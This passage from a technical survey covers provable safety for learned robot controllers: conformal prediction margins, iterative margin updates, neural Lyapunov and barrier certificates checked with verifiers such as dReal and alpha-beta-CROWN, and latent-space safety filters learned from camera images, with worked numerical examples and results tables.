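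SI-OCP compares the measured change in state over the last half second with the change the model predicted. Its score is the largest mismatch over any part of that half second. For example, an unexplained acceleration of 0.4 m/s² for 0.2 seconds produces a mismatch of 0.08 m/s. The outcome of each prediction is known only half a second later, so a planner that runs 20 times a second needs ten bounds in rotation. Each bound adapts much as it would in adaptive conformal inference.

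The planner needs a limit on the disturbance itself. If the disturbance cannot change faster than a known rate L, a high peak must last for some time and leave a visible mismatch. A bound q on the mismatch therefore limits the peak to

√(2Lq),

provided that q is small enough for the peak to rise and fade within the half second. With L = 4 m/s² per second and q = 0.08 m/s, the disturbance cannot exceed 0.8 m/s².

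The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the robot stays safe throughout its next planning period with an average probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee applies to the robot's actual safety, whereas ACoFi's applies only to a learned estimate of it. Because the probability is averaged over time, unsafe periods may still cluster. The theorem assumes that L is known and that the planner can always find a safe plan under the current bound.

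Cherenson and Panagou simulated a quadrotor flying 9 m in 5 seconds through a narrow gap between obstacles, in changing wind. A neural network learned the air forces during the flight by adjusting all its weights. The SI-OCP bound held 98.77 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent, and the quadrotor passed through the gap. A bound from a disturbance observer held only 50 percent of the time, and the quadrotor hit an obstacle. When the network could not adapt, its model was less accurate and the SI-OCP bound widened accordingly. The bound still held 94 percent of the time, but it was too wide for the quadrotor to enter the gap.

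The five-second flight was too short to test the long-run theorem because, at 20 updates a second, each of the ten bounds was updated at most ten times. The simulated force also included random noise, which strictly speaking violates the assumption that the disturbance changes at a limited rate.

### Preparing for a different environment

*Robust conformal prediction* widens the bound in advance to allow for a limited change in conditions. Suppose the calibrated bound on the distance between a pedestrian's actual and predicted positions is 0.5 m. If new conditions can increase each error by at most 0.2 m, a bound of 0.7 m keeps the original coverage. It is hard to justify an allowance that is still small enough to leave the robot room to move.

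In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the mismatch between calibration data and current conditions, then allow for what remains. Their simulated car measures how fast nearby road users move sideways, as an indicator of current conditions. A *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, then generates artificial prediction errors for those conditions. The car calibrates on these errors and adds an allowance for the difference between them and real ones. The calibration score is the largest scaled error over all times and road users, so the bound covers the whole run.

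In each run, the car is then guaranteed to avoid every collision with at least the chosen probability, provided the allowance is large enough and the planner always finds a plan. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that determining the necessary allowance requires prior knowledge. They estimate it from some data from the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments on record. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

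They tested four versions in a corridor with two other road users, in ten environments that differed from the original calibration data. In one set of tests, the car planned once and then followed its plan. Collisions were frequent with the old calibration data, and some occurred with artificial data and no allowance. Both versions with an allowance reached the 90 percent coverage target in all ten environments and had almost no collisions.

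When the car replanned at every step, even the versions with poor coverage had few collisions. Frequent replanning therefore prevented many of the accidents that a wrong bound would have caused, but the safety proof still fails when the bound is wrong. Each calculation took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial samples, but the simulated car moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real car might need a faster method to replan as often.

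### A margin that changes its own data

The robust method of Rahaman and colleagues assumes that other road users do not react to the car. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when road users do react. Suppose a car keeps 2 m away from a pedestrian's predicted path, and recordings of its drives show that pedestrians stray much less than that. If an engineer then reduces the margin, the car passes closer and pedestrians may react differently, so the recordings no longer show how far they will stray.

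A robot alone can have the same problem, because a new margin takes it to new states, where its model may be less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. In the example, a robot is x metres from a wall. Its model assumes it moves at the commanded velocity, but it actually moves in the opposite direction at 1 + x times the commanded speed.

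In the calibration runs, the robot starts up to 1 m from the wall and receives a steady command to move towards it at 0.3 m/s for two seconds. The robot moves away instead, so every run is safe, and in 90 percent of runs the model's error never exceeds 1.34 m/s. With this margin and a gain of 0.5, a barrier filter at x metres from the wall must command a speed of at least 1.34 − 0.5x m/s away from it. At 1 m, the filter commands 0.84 m/s away from the wall, but the robot drives towards it at 1.68 m/s. The error is 2.52 m/s, almost twice the margin, and every run ends in a collision.

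The proposed repair is to change the margin in stages and to allow for the effect of each change. Let r be the present margin, q the bound calibrated on runs with that margin, and r′ the next margin. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit can change a run's largest error by at most κ. The next margin must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid choice is about 1.23. Moving straight to 1 would be unsafe because the errors could reach 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. The engineer instead records new runs at 1.23, calibrates again and takes another step.

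Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next run stays in the safe set for its full duration with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee applies after each change of margin, but the first margin needs a separate justification. The earlier planning method assumes that the first margin is safe, for example because no pedestrian ever strays more than 2 m. The later method does not need a safe first margin, but without one the first set of runs has no guarantee.

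The value of κ is hard to justify because it depends on Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, and its formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the gap between two nearby paths can grow by a factor of e every second, it can grow by a factor of about 160,000 in 12 seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore also allow this sensitivity to be estimated from data, which lowers the confidence in the result.

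They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles in 12 seconds. They updated the margin 20 times, using 200 calibration runs each time, and evaluated each final margin in 500 runs.

| Method | Final margin | Runs with errors within the margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | not reported | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
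| Recalibrated, no allowance for the change | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with the allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the last method met the 90 percent coverage target, although its margin was just 6 percent wider than the one calibrated once. All three margins prevented every collision, so the maze results show better coverage but not better safety. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that all 20 margins were valid. It allows a 5 percent risk of unlucky calibration data at each update, and over 20 updates these risks can add up to 100 percent.

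Updating the margin helped a simulated quadrotor complete an obstacle course. With an initial margin of 2, the drone tried to fly around the obstacles altogether. A single calibration reduced the margin to 0.671, which was still too wide, and the drone got stuck. Its abrupt stops had increased the model's error, so a smaller margin led to smoother flight and smaller errors. After repeated updates, the drone consistently flew through the course while keeping the required distance from the obstacles.

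## Can the safety certificate itself be a neural network?

Conformal prediction can supply the margin for a barrier filter, but someone must first find the barrier function. A stability proof likewise requires finding a Lyapunov function. When a designer cannot derive such a *certificate* by hand, a neural network can learn one from sampled states. The learned certificate may be wrong between the samples, so a proof requires a check that covers every state.

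### Why learn a certificate?

Older methods restrict the shape of the certificate. The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, replaces the robot's equations with linear ones that are accurate near the target. It yields a controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function, but the proof holds only in that region. *Sum-of-squares* methods search for a polynomial Lyapunov function. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, point out that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

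Hamilton-Jacobi reachability allows a safe set of any shape, but Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* that the computation it requires still grows exponentially, even on graphics processors (GPUs).

A poor certificate restricts a robot more than necessary. It may prove only a small region of attraction, even though the controller could bring the robot to its target from many more states.

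### The learn-and-check loop

Neural Lyapunov Control trains a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. The method needs the robot's equations to calculate how fast V changes in any state. V is a network with *tanh* neurons because the proof needs V's slope everywhere, and ReLU neurons have corners where the slope is undefined. The controller starts from the LQR solution, and V starts from random weights.

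Training minimises the *Lyapunov risk*, which penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions at N sampled states:

(1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The target is at x = 0. A state where V is 0.2 but rising at 0.3 per second adds 0.3 to the sum. A state where V is −0.1 and falling adds 0.1. A state that meets both conditions adds nothing.

Zero risk at the samples leaves the states between them unchecked. A second program, the *falsifier*, therefore looks for any state in the chosen domain that satisfies

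‖x‖² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt(x) ≥ 0).

If the falsifier finds a state that violates the certificate's conditions, training resumes with that state added to the data. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

Chang and colleagues used *dReal* as the falsifier, a solver for logical conditions on real numbers, including conditions with sines and exponentials. No program can decide all such questions exactly, so dReal allows a small error δ in one direction. Its reports that no violation exists are exact, but a state it reports as a violation may only come close to violating the conditions. For example, if δ is 0.01, it might report a state where V falls at 0.005 per second. Such a false alarm only adds a harmless training point.

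In four simulated problems, the learned certificates enlarged the region of attraction by 300 to 600 percent compared with LQR. Computing time rose steeply with the difficulty of the problem. Balancing a two-link robot, which has four state variables, took about 235 times the training time and 760 times the solver time of balancing a pendulum, which has two. In most cases, *Neural Lyapunov Control* used a network only for V and paired it with a linear controller. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used networks for both V and the controller, and El Mabsout reports that finding such a pair took three days on a powerful machine.

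The dReal solver is still used for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used it to certify a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height in a system with three state variables.

### What the solver's acceptance proves

When dReal accepts a certificate, V is positive and falling everywhere in the domain except in a small ball around the target. The proved region of attraction is a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits entirely within the domain. The proof doesn't extend to the whole domain, because a robot near the edge may leave it while V is still falling, and dReal hasn't checked what happens outside.

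The check excludes the ball, whose radius is √ε, because numerical errors make the conditions hard to check where V is almost zero. The radius was 0.2 in a domain of radius 6 for the pendulum, and 0.1 in a domain of radius 0.5 for the two-link robot, so the robot's unchecked ball was a fifth as wide as its domain. Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly for two of the four systems to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

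Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found a more serious problem with *Neural Lyapunov Control*. A hovering drone can rest at its target only if the controller commands exactly the thrust that cancels its weight there. *Neural Lyapunov Control* did not handle this requirement correctly, so the target was not a resting point and the claim that the system converges to it was unsound.

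Li and colleagues build the requirement into their controller and prove a weaker property. They choose two levels, c₁ < c₂, and check that V falls wherever it lies between them and that the robot cannot leave the domain. Every path that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The proof does not have to cover the states closest to the target, and the result is sufficient for most practical purposes if c₁ is small enough.

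### Bounds that get tighter as the boxes get smaller

*α,β-CROWN* is a verifier that calculates a provable lower bound on a function. If the function is the decrease in V over one step and the bound is positive, the Lyapunov condition holds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the verifier's two main techniques, *bound propagation* and *branch-and-bound*.

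A function with two ReLU neurons is enough to show both. Suppose V decreases by

F(x) = 0.3 + 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 0.5)

for states x from −1 to 1. The lowest value of F is 0.3, but the verifier does not know this yet.

The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron outputs at least 0 and the second at most 0.5, so F is at least 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2. This bound is too loose to be useful, because it combines an output of the first neuron that occurs only when x ≤ 0 with an output of the second that occurs only at x = 1.

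Bound propagation avoids part of this error by replacing each neuron with a straight line in x. The second neuron never exceeds 0.25(x + 1), and the first is never below αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Therefore

F(x) ≥ −0.45 + (2α − 0.75)x.

The verifier adjusts the slope α to get the best bound. With α = 0.375, the term in x disappears and F is at least −0.45, which is better but still inconclusive.

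Branch-and-bound now splits the range at zero. Left of zero, both neurons are inactive and F is exactly 0.3. Right of zero, the first neuron outputs x and the second never exceeds 0.5x, so F is at least 0.3 + 0.5x. The condition holds on both halves, which completes the proof.

For a robot, the ranges are boxes in the state space, and the function includes the controller, the dynamics model and V. The program first searches for a counterexample by following the function's slope downhill from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries one pass of bound propagation and then splits boxes, tens of thousands at a time on a GPU. It stops when every box passes, when it finds a counterexample, or when it runs out of time, which leaves the question open.

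A region of attraction is rarely a box, so the condition needs an escape clause. For every state x in a box B, with next state x⁺, the verifier checks that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B.

States with V(x) ≥ ρ lie outside the claimed region, so they pass automatically. From every other state, V must shrink by at least the fraction κ and the robot must remain in the box.

The same program can verify neural barrier functions, which are networks that replace h in a barrier filter. At each state in the safe set, it must find an allowed command that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh. For many robots, dh/dt is linear in the command, so the program only needs to check the extreme commands. A drone with four motors, each running between zero and full power, has 16 extreme commands. Because the check includes the motors' limits, it rules out filters that require more force than the robot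 can produce. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) found that bound propagation was much faster than solver-based methods on the same networks and could handle much larger ones.

### How large a system can be verified?

Li and colleagues compared the two programs in their 2025 experiments on robots whose motion follows continuous-time equations.

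| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | no result | 209,504 s |

With two variables, α,β-CROWN was between about 30 and 10,000 times as fast. The cart-pole took 21 hours, and the planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, took 58 hours. Unlike the other proofs, the quadrotor proof shows only that the drone can never leave a certain set of states, not that it converges to its target.

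Li and colleagues had no proof for a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, and they could find states that violated the Lyapunov condition even after long training. They simulated more than a million flights from the claimed region, and all converged. At 95 percent confidence, this result allows a failure rate of up to about three in a million for starting states drawn the same way.

Continuous-time proofs are slow partly because they multiply the slope of V by the robot's velocity, and straight lines bound products poorly. Models that advance in fixed time steps avoid this multiplication. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) verified a planar quadrotor modeled this way in 49 seconds. An eight-variable version, in which the controller has to estimate the drone's state from incomplete measurements, took 0.8 hours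 and 2.7 billion boxes, compared with 12 boxes for one of the pendulums.

The verified region filled only about 0.1 percent of the eight-variable box. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since a box with 43 percent of the original width in every direction has the same volume. But verification takes much more computation as variables are added, because halving a box once in every direction produces 4 boxes with two variables, 256 with eight and 4,096 with twelve. Wei and colleagues, whose Lipschitz-limited networks speed up verification, acknowledge that the computation can become intractable as the number of variables grows.

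α,β-CROWN came first among the 13 tools in the 2026 international competition for neural network verifiers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One set of test problems asks for proofs of neural safety certificates on nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables.

Verifiers are software and can contain bugs. The verification competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems contain hidden counterexamples. Rounding is another problem, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot fully settle cases very close to the limit.

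### Training a network to be easy to verify

Training on counterexamples corrects only actual violations. The two-neuron function F has none, so such training would not change it, even though the first bound is −0.45 and the verifier has to split the range. In a large network, a similar gap between the true values and the bounds can require billions of splits.

*CT-BaB*, by Shi and colleagues, trains on boxes of states instead of single states. For each box, it calculates the bound that the verifier would use and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. If a box still fails, the program splits it and continues training on the halves. A certificate can pass trivially if its region shrinks to almost nothing, so another penalty discourages small regions. The final verification starts from the boxes made during training.

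The table compares CT-BaB with an earlier method that trained on counterexamples. Both used α,β-CROWN for the final proof.

| System | State variables | Proof time, counterexamples | Proof time, CT-BaB | Size of CT-BaB's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times as large |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16 times as large |
| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times as large |

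CT-BaB proved larger regions in less time. Part of the gain came from reusing the boxes. Without this reuse, the six-variable proof took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the eight-variable proof did not finish in 12 hours. Training often took longer than with the earlier method, but Shi and colleagues report that the total time for the largest system was lower.

Training on counterexamples can work if it starts from a good certificate. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues first estimates the region of attraction by simulating short stretches of motion. It samples states inside and outside the estimate, so that training can enlarge the region as well as correct it. The second stage then searches for counterexamples. On the cart-pole, this method produced a formally verified controller in every run, but in none when the first stage was left out.

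### Certificates that hold for most states

Sampling can support a weaker claim for robots with too many variables to verify. *DeepReach*, published by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin in 2021, replaces the Hamilton-Jacobi grid with a neural network. Training samples random states and times and adjusts the network until its output approximately satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there. This loses the grid's guarantee, because the network may give a positive safety value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

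*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) restores a probabilistic guarantee for a learned value function of this type. Let V be the true value and V̂ the learned one. The method uses conformal prediction to find a correction δ such that

Pr(V(x) ≤ 0 given that V̂(x) > δ) < ε,

and then subtracts δ from the learned value everywhere. If δ is 0.2 m, a state with a learned margin of 0.15 m no longer counts as safe. The correction does not change the slopes of the function, which a barrier filter uses to choose its commands.

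*CP-NCBF* (2025) uses conformal prediction to do the same for neural barrier functions. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) applies the idea to barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. The network must meet separate conditions on safe states, on unsafe states and on how fast h may fall, and each condition gets its own margin.

The number of samples needed for such a claim does not depend on the number of state variables. If 3,000 randomly chosen states from the claimed safe set are all found to be safe, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 0.1 percent of the set is unsafe. However, that 0.1 percent can still cover a wide range of values in every state variable. In a twelve-dimensional box, a smaller box half as wide in every direction takes up only 0.5¹², or about 0.02 percent, of the volume, so random samples could easily miss it.

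The robot may also spend far more than 0.1 percent of its time in the unsafe part, because it doesn't visit states at random. A filter that intervenes late lets the policy drive the robot to the edge of the safe set, where a small error in V̂ matters most.

Sampling is weaker than proof because a certificate can be wrong even when every sampled trajectory converges. Li and colleagues found this when they trained cart-pole controllers with only the first of their two stages. In every run, all the sampled trajectories converged, but formal verification failed. The controllers may still have been stable, because V can violate the Lyapunov condition even when the robot is stable.

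### A filter with a quadratic program inside

Yin and colleagues make verification easier by giving the network a simpler structure. They start from the predictive filter. When its model is linear, the search for a safe plan is a quadratic program:

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0.

Here y is the list of planned commands, x is the state, and P and q measure the difference from the policy's command. Normally an engineer calculates H, W and b from a dynamics model. Yin and colleagues instead let reinforcement learning choose them, with penalties for violating the safety limits and for changing commands unnecessarily. The filter solves the program in ten fixed steps, each of which works like a layer of a ReLU network.

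In a simulated cart-pole task, researchers added increasingly strong errors to a conventional controller's commands. At the strongest level, the unfiltered controller violated a limit in 85 percent of steps. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6 percent, and the learned quadratic program had no violations in 100 runs. A conventional predictive filter with a linear model failed because it could no longer find a safe plan. The learned quadratic program also needed only about 1/36 as many arithmetic operations per step as the conventional filter.

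The solution of a quadratic program obeys known equations, so an engineer can write a single optimisation problem to check whether any safe state and requested command would lead to an unsafe next state. If the worst case is safe, the safe set is forward invariant. The problem is hard to solve exactly, but a standard relaxation gives a bound on the worst case that may be enough to prove invariance.

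For example, let the next state be x + u, let the safe states run from −1 to 1, and suppose the filter has learned the constraint

−0.9 − x ≤ u ≤ 0.9 − x.

Whatever the policy requests, the next state lies between −0.9 and 0.9. The engineer can verify this without knowing anything about the policy.

Training is model-free, but the proof needs an exact linear model to predict the next state. It also assumes that the filter solves the quadratic program completely, which ten steps may not do. Yin and colleagues report violation rates but no completed certificate for any of their test systems. The cart-pole is nonlinear, so their theorem does not cover it, although the filter performed very well on that task.

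### Does a proof about the model protect the robot?

El Mabsout suggests that the solver's check might not change how often a real robot fails, since every model differs from the robot. A violation that dReal finds in a tiny region may matter less than the model's error. He also points to research on *almost Lyapunov functions*, which can prove stability even if the Lyapunov condition fails in some places.

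The check does catch certificates that are wrong even for the model. Chang and colleagues ran dReal on Lyapunov functions from the sum-of-squares method, and only the one for the pendulum passed. But correcting such errors does not answer the objection. Chang, Li, Shi, Yin and their colleagues also ran all their experiments in simulation, so the results can't show whether verified certificates reduce failures on real robots.

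A better reply is to verify the certificate against a set of models that is large enough to contain the robot. The tutorial by Li and colleagues treats the unknown disturbance as an extra input to the verifier. Suppose that V shrinks by at least a fraction κ in each step, except that the disturbance may add up to d. From any state with V(x) ≤ ρ,

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + d,

which is at most ρ if d ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the robot stays in the set as long as the disturbance adds no more than 0.1 per step. Each extra input makes verification more expensive, however. Six state variables and two disturbances give the verifier an eight-dimensional box.

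Wei and colleagues let the disturbance limit depend on the state, so a designer can allow for larger errors where the model is less accurate. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) covers uncertainty about the robot's parameters by training the Lyapunov function and controller over a range of parameter values as well as states. The controller depends on the parameters, so it needs their current values.

The set can also surround a learned dynamics model. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues that proves stability for a neural model and uses Lipschitz bounds to extend the result to the true dynamics. If the Lyapunov function V has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the model's predicted rate of change is wrong by at most 0.05, the error can raise dV/dt by at most 0.1. V therefore also decreases under the true dynamics wherever it falls faster than 0.1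 per second under the model. The designer still has to justify the 0.05 error bound.

Verifying Yin and colleagues' type of filter against a set of models can reveal failures that a check against a single model misses. In the example above, suppose the motors are 20 percent stronger than the model assumes. From x = −1, the filter allows u = 1.9, and the robot moves to −1 + 1.2 × 1.9 = 1.28, outside the safe set. Verification against all motor strengths from 80 to 120 percent of the assumed value would find this failure. Replacing 0.9 with 0.66 in both limits makes the filter safe for the whole range, but the policy can then use less of the safe set. Even with these tighter limits, the robot can still reach 1.49 if the motors are 50 percent stronger than assumed.

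## What can be guaranteed when danger must be judged from camera or lidar data?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the robot can measure its state and that the designer can specify which states are dangerous. Neither assumption holds for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The camera images don't show where the sweets lie inside the bag, nobody has practical equations for how a soft bag moves in a gripper, and there is no simple formula for a spill. A small vehicle crossing rocks poses similar problems, because whether it tips over or gets stuck depends on its tyres, suspension and momentum as well as on the ground. In such cases the designer must learn the state, the dynamics and the safe set from data, and an error in any of the three can cause a filter to let through a dangerous command.

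### Estimating the state first

A *modular* design keeps the earlier proofs and adds a perception network that estimates the state from each image. The designer bounds the estimation error, and the filter allows only actions that are safe for every state within that bound of the estimate.

Suppose the braking drone uses a camera to estimate its height to within 0.1 m and its speed to within 0.2 m/s. The air may push it down by up to 2 m/s², so its worst-case stopping distance is v²/4. At an estimated speed of 2 m/s, the true speed could be 2.2 m/s, which requires 1.21 m to stop. The true height could also be 0.1 m lower than estimated, so the drone must brake at an estimated height of 1.31 m, instead of the 1.0 m that would be enough with exact measurements. *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control* (Chou, 2022) takes this approach to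 planning from images, bounding both the estimation error and the resulting deviation from the planned path.

Conformal prediction can bound the estimation error for new images taken in similar conditions. But if the network fails to detect a glass door, its distance estimate may be wrong by several metres. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* that earlier methods assumed a single observation reveals the whole state with bounded error. This assumption is plausible for a fixed camera that overlooks the scene, but not for a camera or lidar scanner on the robot, which sees only part of the scene.

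A modular design also discards everything that the designer did not include in the state. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss of information as a reason to consider *end-to-end* designs, which learn directly from observations. For the bag of sweets, it is hard to say what the state should include.

### Learning a safety value from images

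*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a four-part, end-to-end filter for this task.

The world model uses an encoder to convert the camera images into a *latent* z, a list of numbers with no assigned meanings. A second network predicts the next latent z′ from recent latents and commands. For the bag task, each latent contained 98,304 numbers. The training data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of the arm picking up the bag safely and 150 of it spilling sweets.

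People labelled the images that showed a spill. A small network ℓ(z), the failure classifier, then learned to output a positive number for safe latents and a negative number for failures.

**The safety value.** If the arm has just jerked the bag upward, the current image may look harmless although a spill is already unavoidable. The filter therefore applies the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion to latents:

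V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′) }.

There are too many numbers to compute V on a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates V and a matching safe policy. Training uses only the world model's predictions, so the robot spills no more sweets during training.

At each step, the filter uses the world model to predict the latent state that would follow the proposed command. If that latent state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the command; otherwise, the safe policy takes over.

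A simulated task shows how the classifier and the value V differ. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a recording where both red blocks fell, V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they were lying down.

Across 50 simulated runs, a red block fell in 20 percent of runs with the filter, compared with 36 percent without it. The arm lifted the green block in every filtered run where no red block fell. With another learned filter, which estimates the risk of failure, a red block fell in 22 percent of runs at the more cautious setting, but the task was left unfinished in 70 percent.

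For the test on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With the seal removed and no filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

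### Where the chain has no guarantee

Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function V can all be wrong. Even with an exact V, any proof would apply only to the world model's predictions.

They measured the combined effect of these errors on a simulated car with three state variables, for which the exact answer could be computed on a grid. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3 percent of states as safe. From 250 starting states where the exact controller avoids the obstacle, the learned safe policy avoided it in 240, and a version that received the true state avoided it in 246. Using images instead of the true state therefore reduced performance only slightly.

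One source of error is the *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes the learning converge. The value that the program learns is

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′) }.

Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The exact value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, the discounted value is positive when the failure is 14 or more steps away, which is just under a second at the arm's 15 steps per second. The threshold of 0.3 used on the real arm would extend the warning to 20 steps. A γ closer to 1 also gives a longer warning.

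Another problem is that the classifier's output jumps between safe and failed. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the Lipschitz constant of V scales with that of the margin function used to compute it. If the margin jumps, V can jump too, leaving the filter unable to determine which of two commands is safer until the last moment. In a similar bag task, a filter of this kind prevented the spill but also stopped the policy from lifting the bag.

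*AnySafe* (2025) defines failure by how similar a latent is to a constraint that can change while the robot operates, and it calibrates the similarity threshold. If V is exact, the designer can calibrate the threshold after training, because subtracting δ from the margin at every moment also lowers the worst margin on every path by δ. This calibration covers the failure set but not the errors that reinforcement learning introduces into V.

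### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar scenes

The bag filter had learned from red Skittles bags, but it also prevented spills with green and purple ones and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model had no data on how they move.

A world model can also predict physically impossible events. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on data in which a car never entered a certain obstacle. The model then predicted that a car driving into the obstacle would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A safety value learned from such predictions is wrongly high when the car is driving into the obstacle.

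The filter *UNISafe* adds *out-of-distribution detection*, which looks for situations unlike the training data. Several networks are trained on the same recordings to predict the next latent. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and may differ elsewhere. The disagreement u is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the spread comes from randomness in the task and not from missing data.

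UNISafe treats strong disagreement as a failure by replacing the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the permitted disagreement and κ > 0 sets the scale. The safety value then also accounts for commands that would lead into unfamiliar territory later, and the safe policy learns to steer away from it. A detector alone could raise an alarm but would not supply a safe command.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

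| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without detection | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as unfamiliarity | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Detection reduced failures by a third relative to the plain latent filter, but the filter intervened about five times as often. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in fewer of these replays with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

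Conformal prediction sets ε from calibration data that contain only familiar recordings, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations. The theorem therefore limits how often the detector mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a danger.

In a test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95 percent of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold ε by 0.3, it detected 43 percent. The higher threshold still satisfies the conformal guarantee because it raises fewer false alarms.

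Predictions can also be wrong for inputs that look familiar. A stiffer bag that produces almost the same latent as a Skittles bag might pass the check, because all the networks could make the same wrong prediction.

### What a latent can distinguish

Some errors remain however well the value is trained. Suppose the braking drone gets only one camera image at a time and is 1 m above the ground. With no push from the air, it needs 0.125 m to stop from 1 m/s and 1.125 m from 3 m/s. If both speeds give the same image, a filter that uses only that image must make the same decision in both cases, even though the drone can stop before hitting the ground only from 1 m/s.

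*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves the general version. If two states share a latent and a command is safe in only one of them, every filter that depends only on the latent and the command is wrong in one of the states. A second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but not information missing from the observation, so the drone would need several images in a row or a speed sensor.

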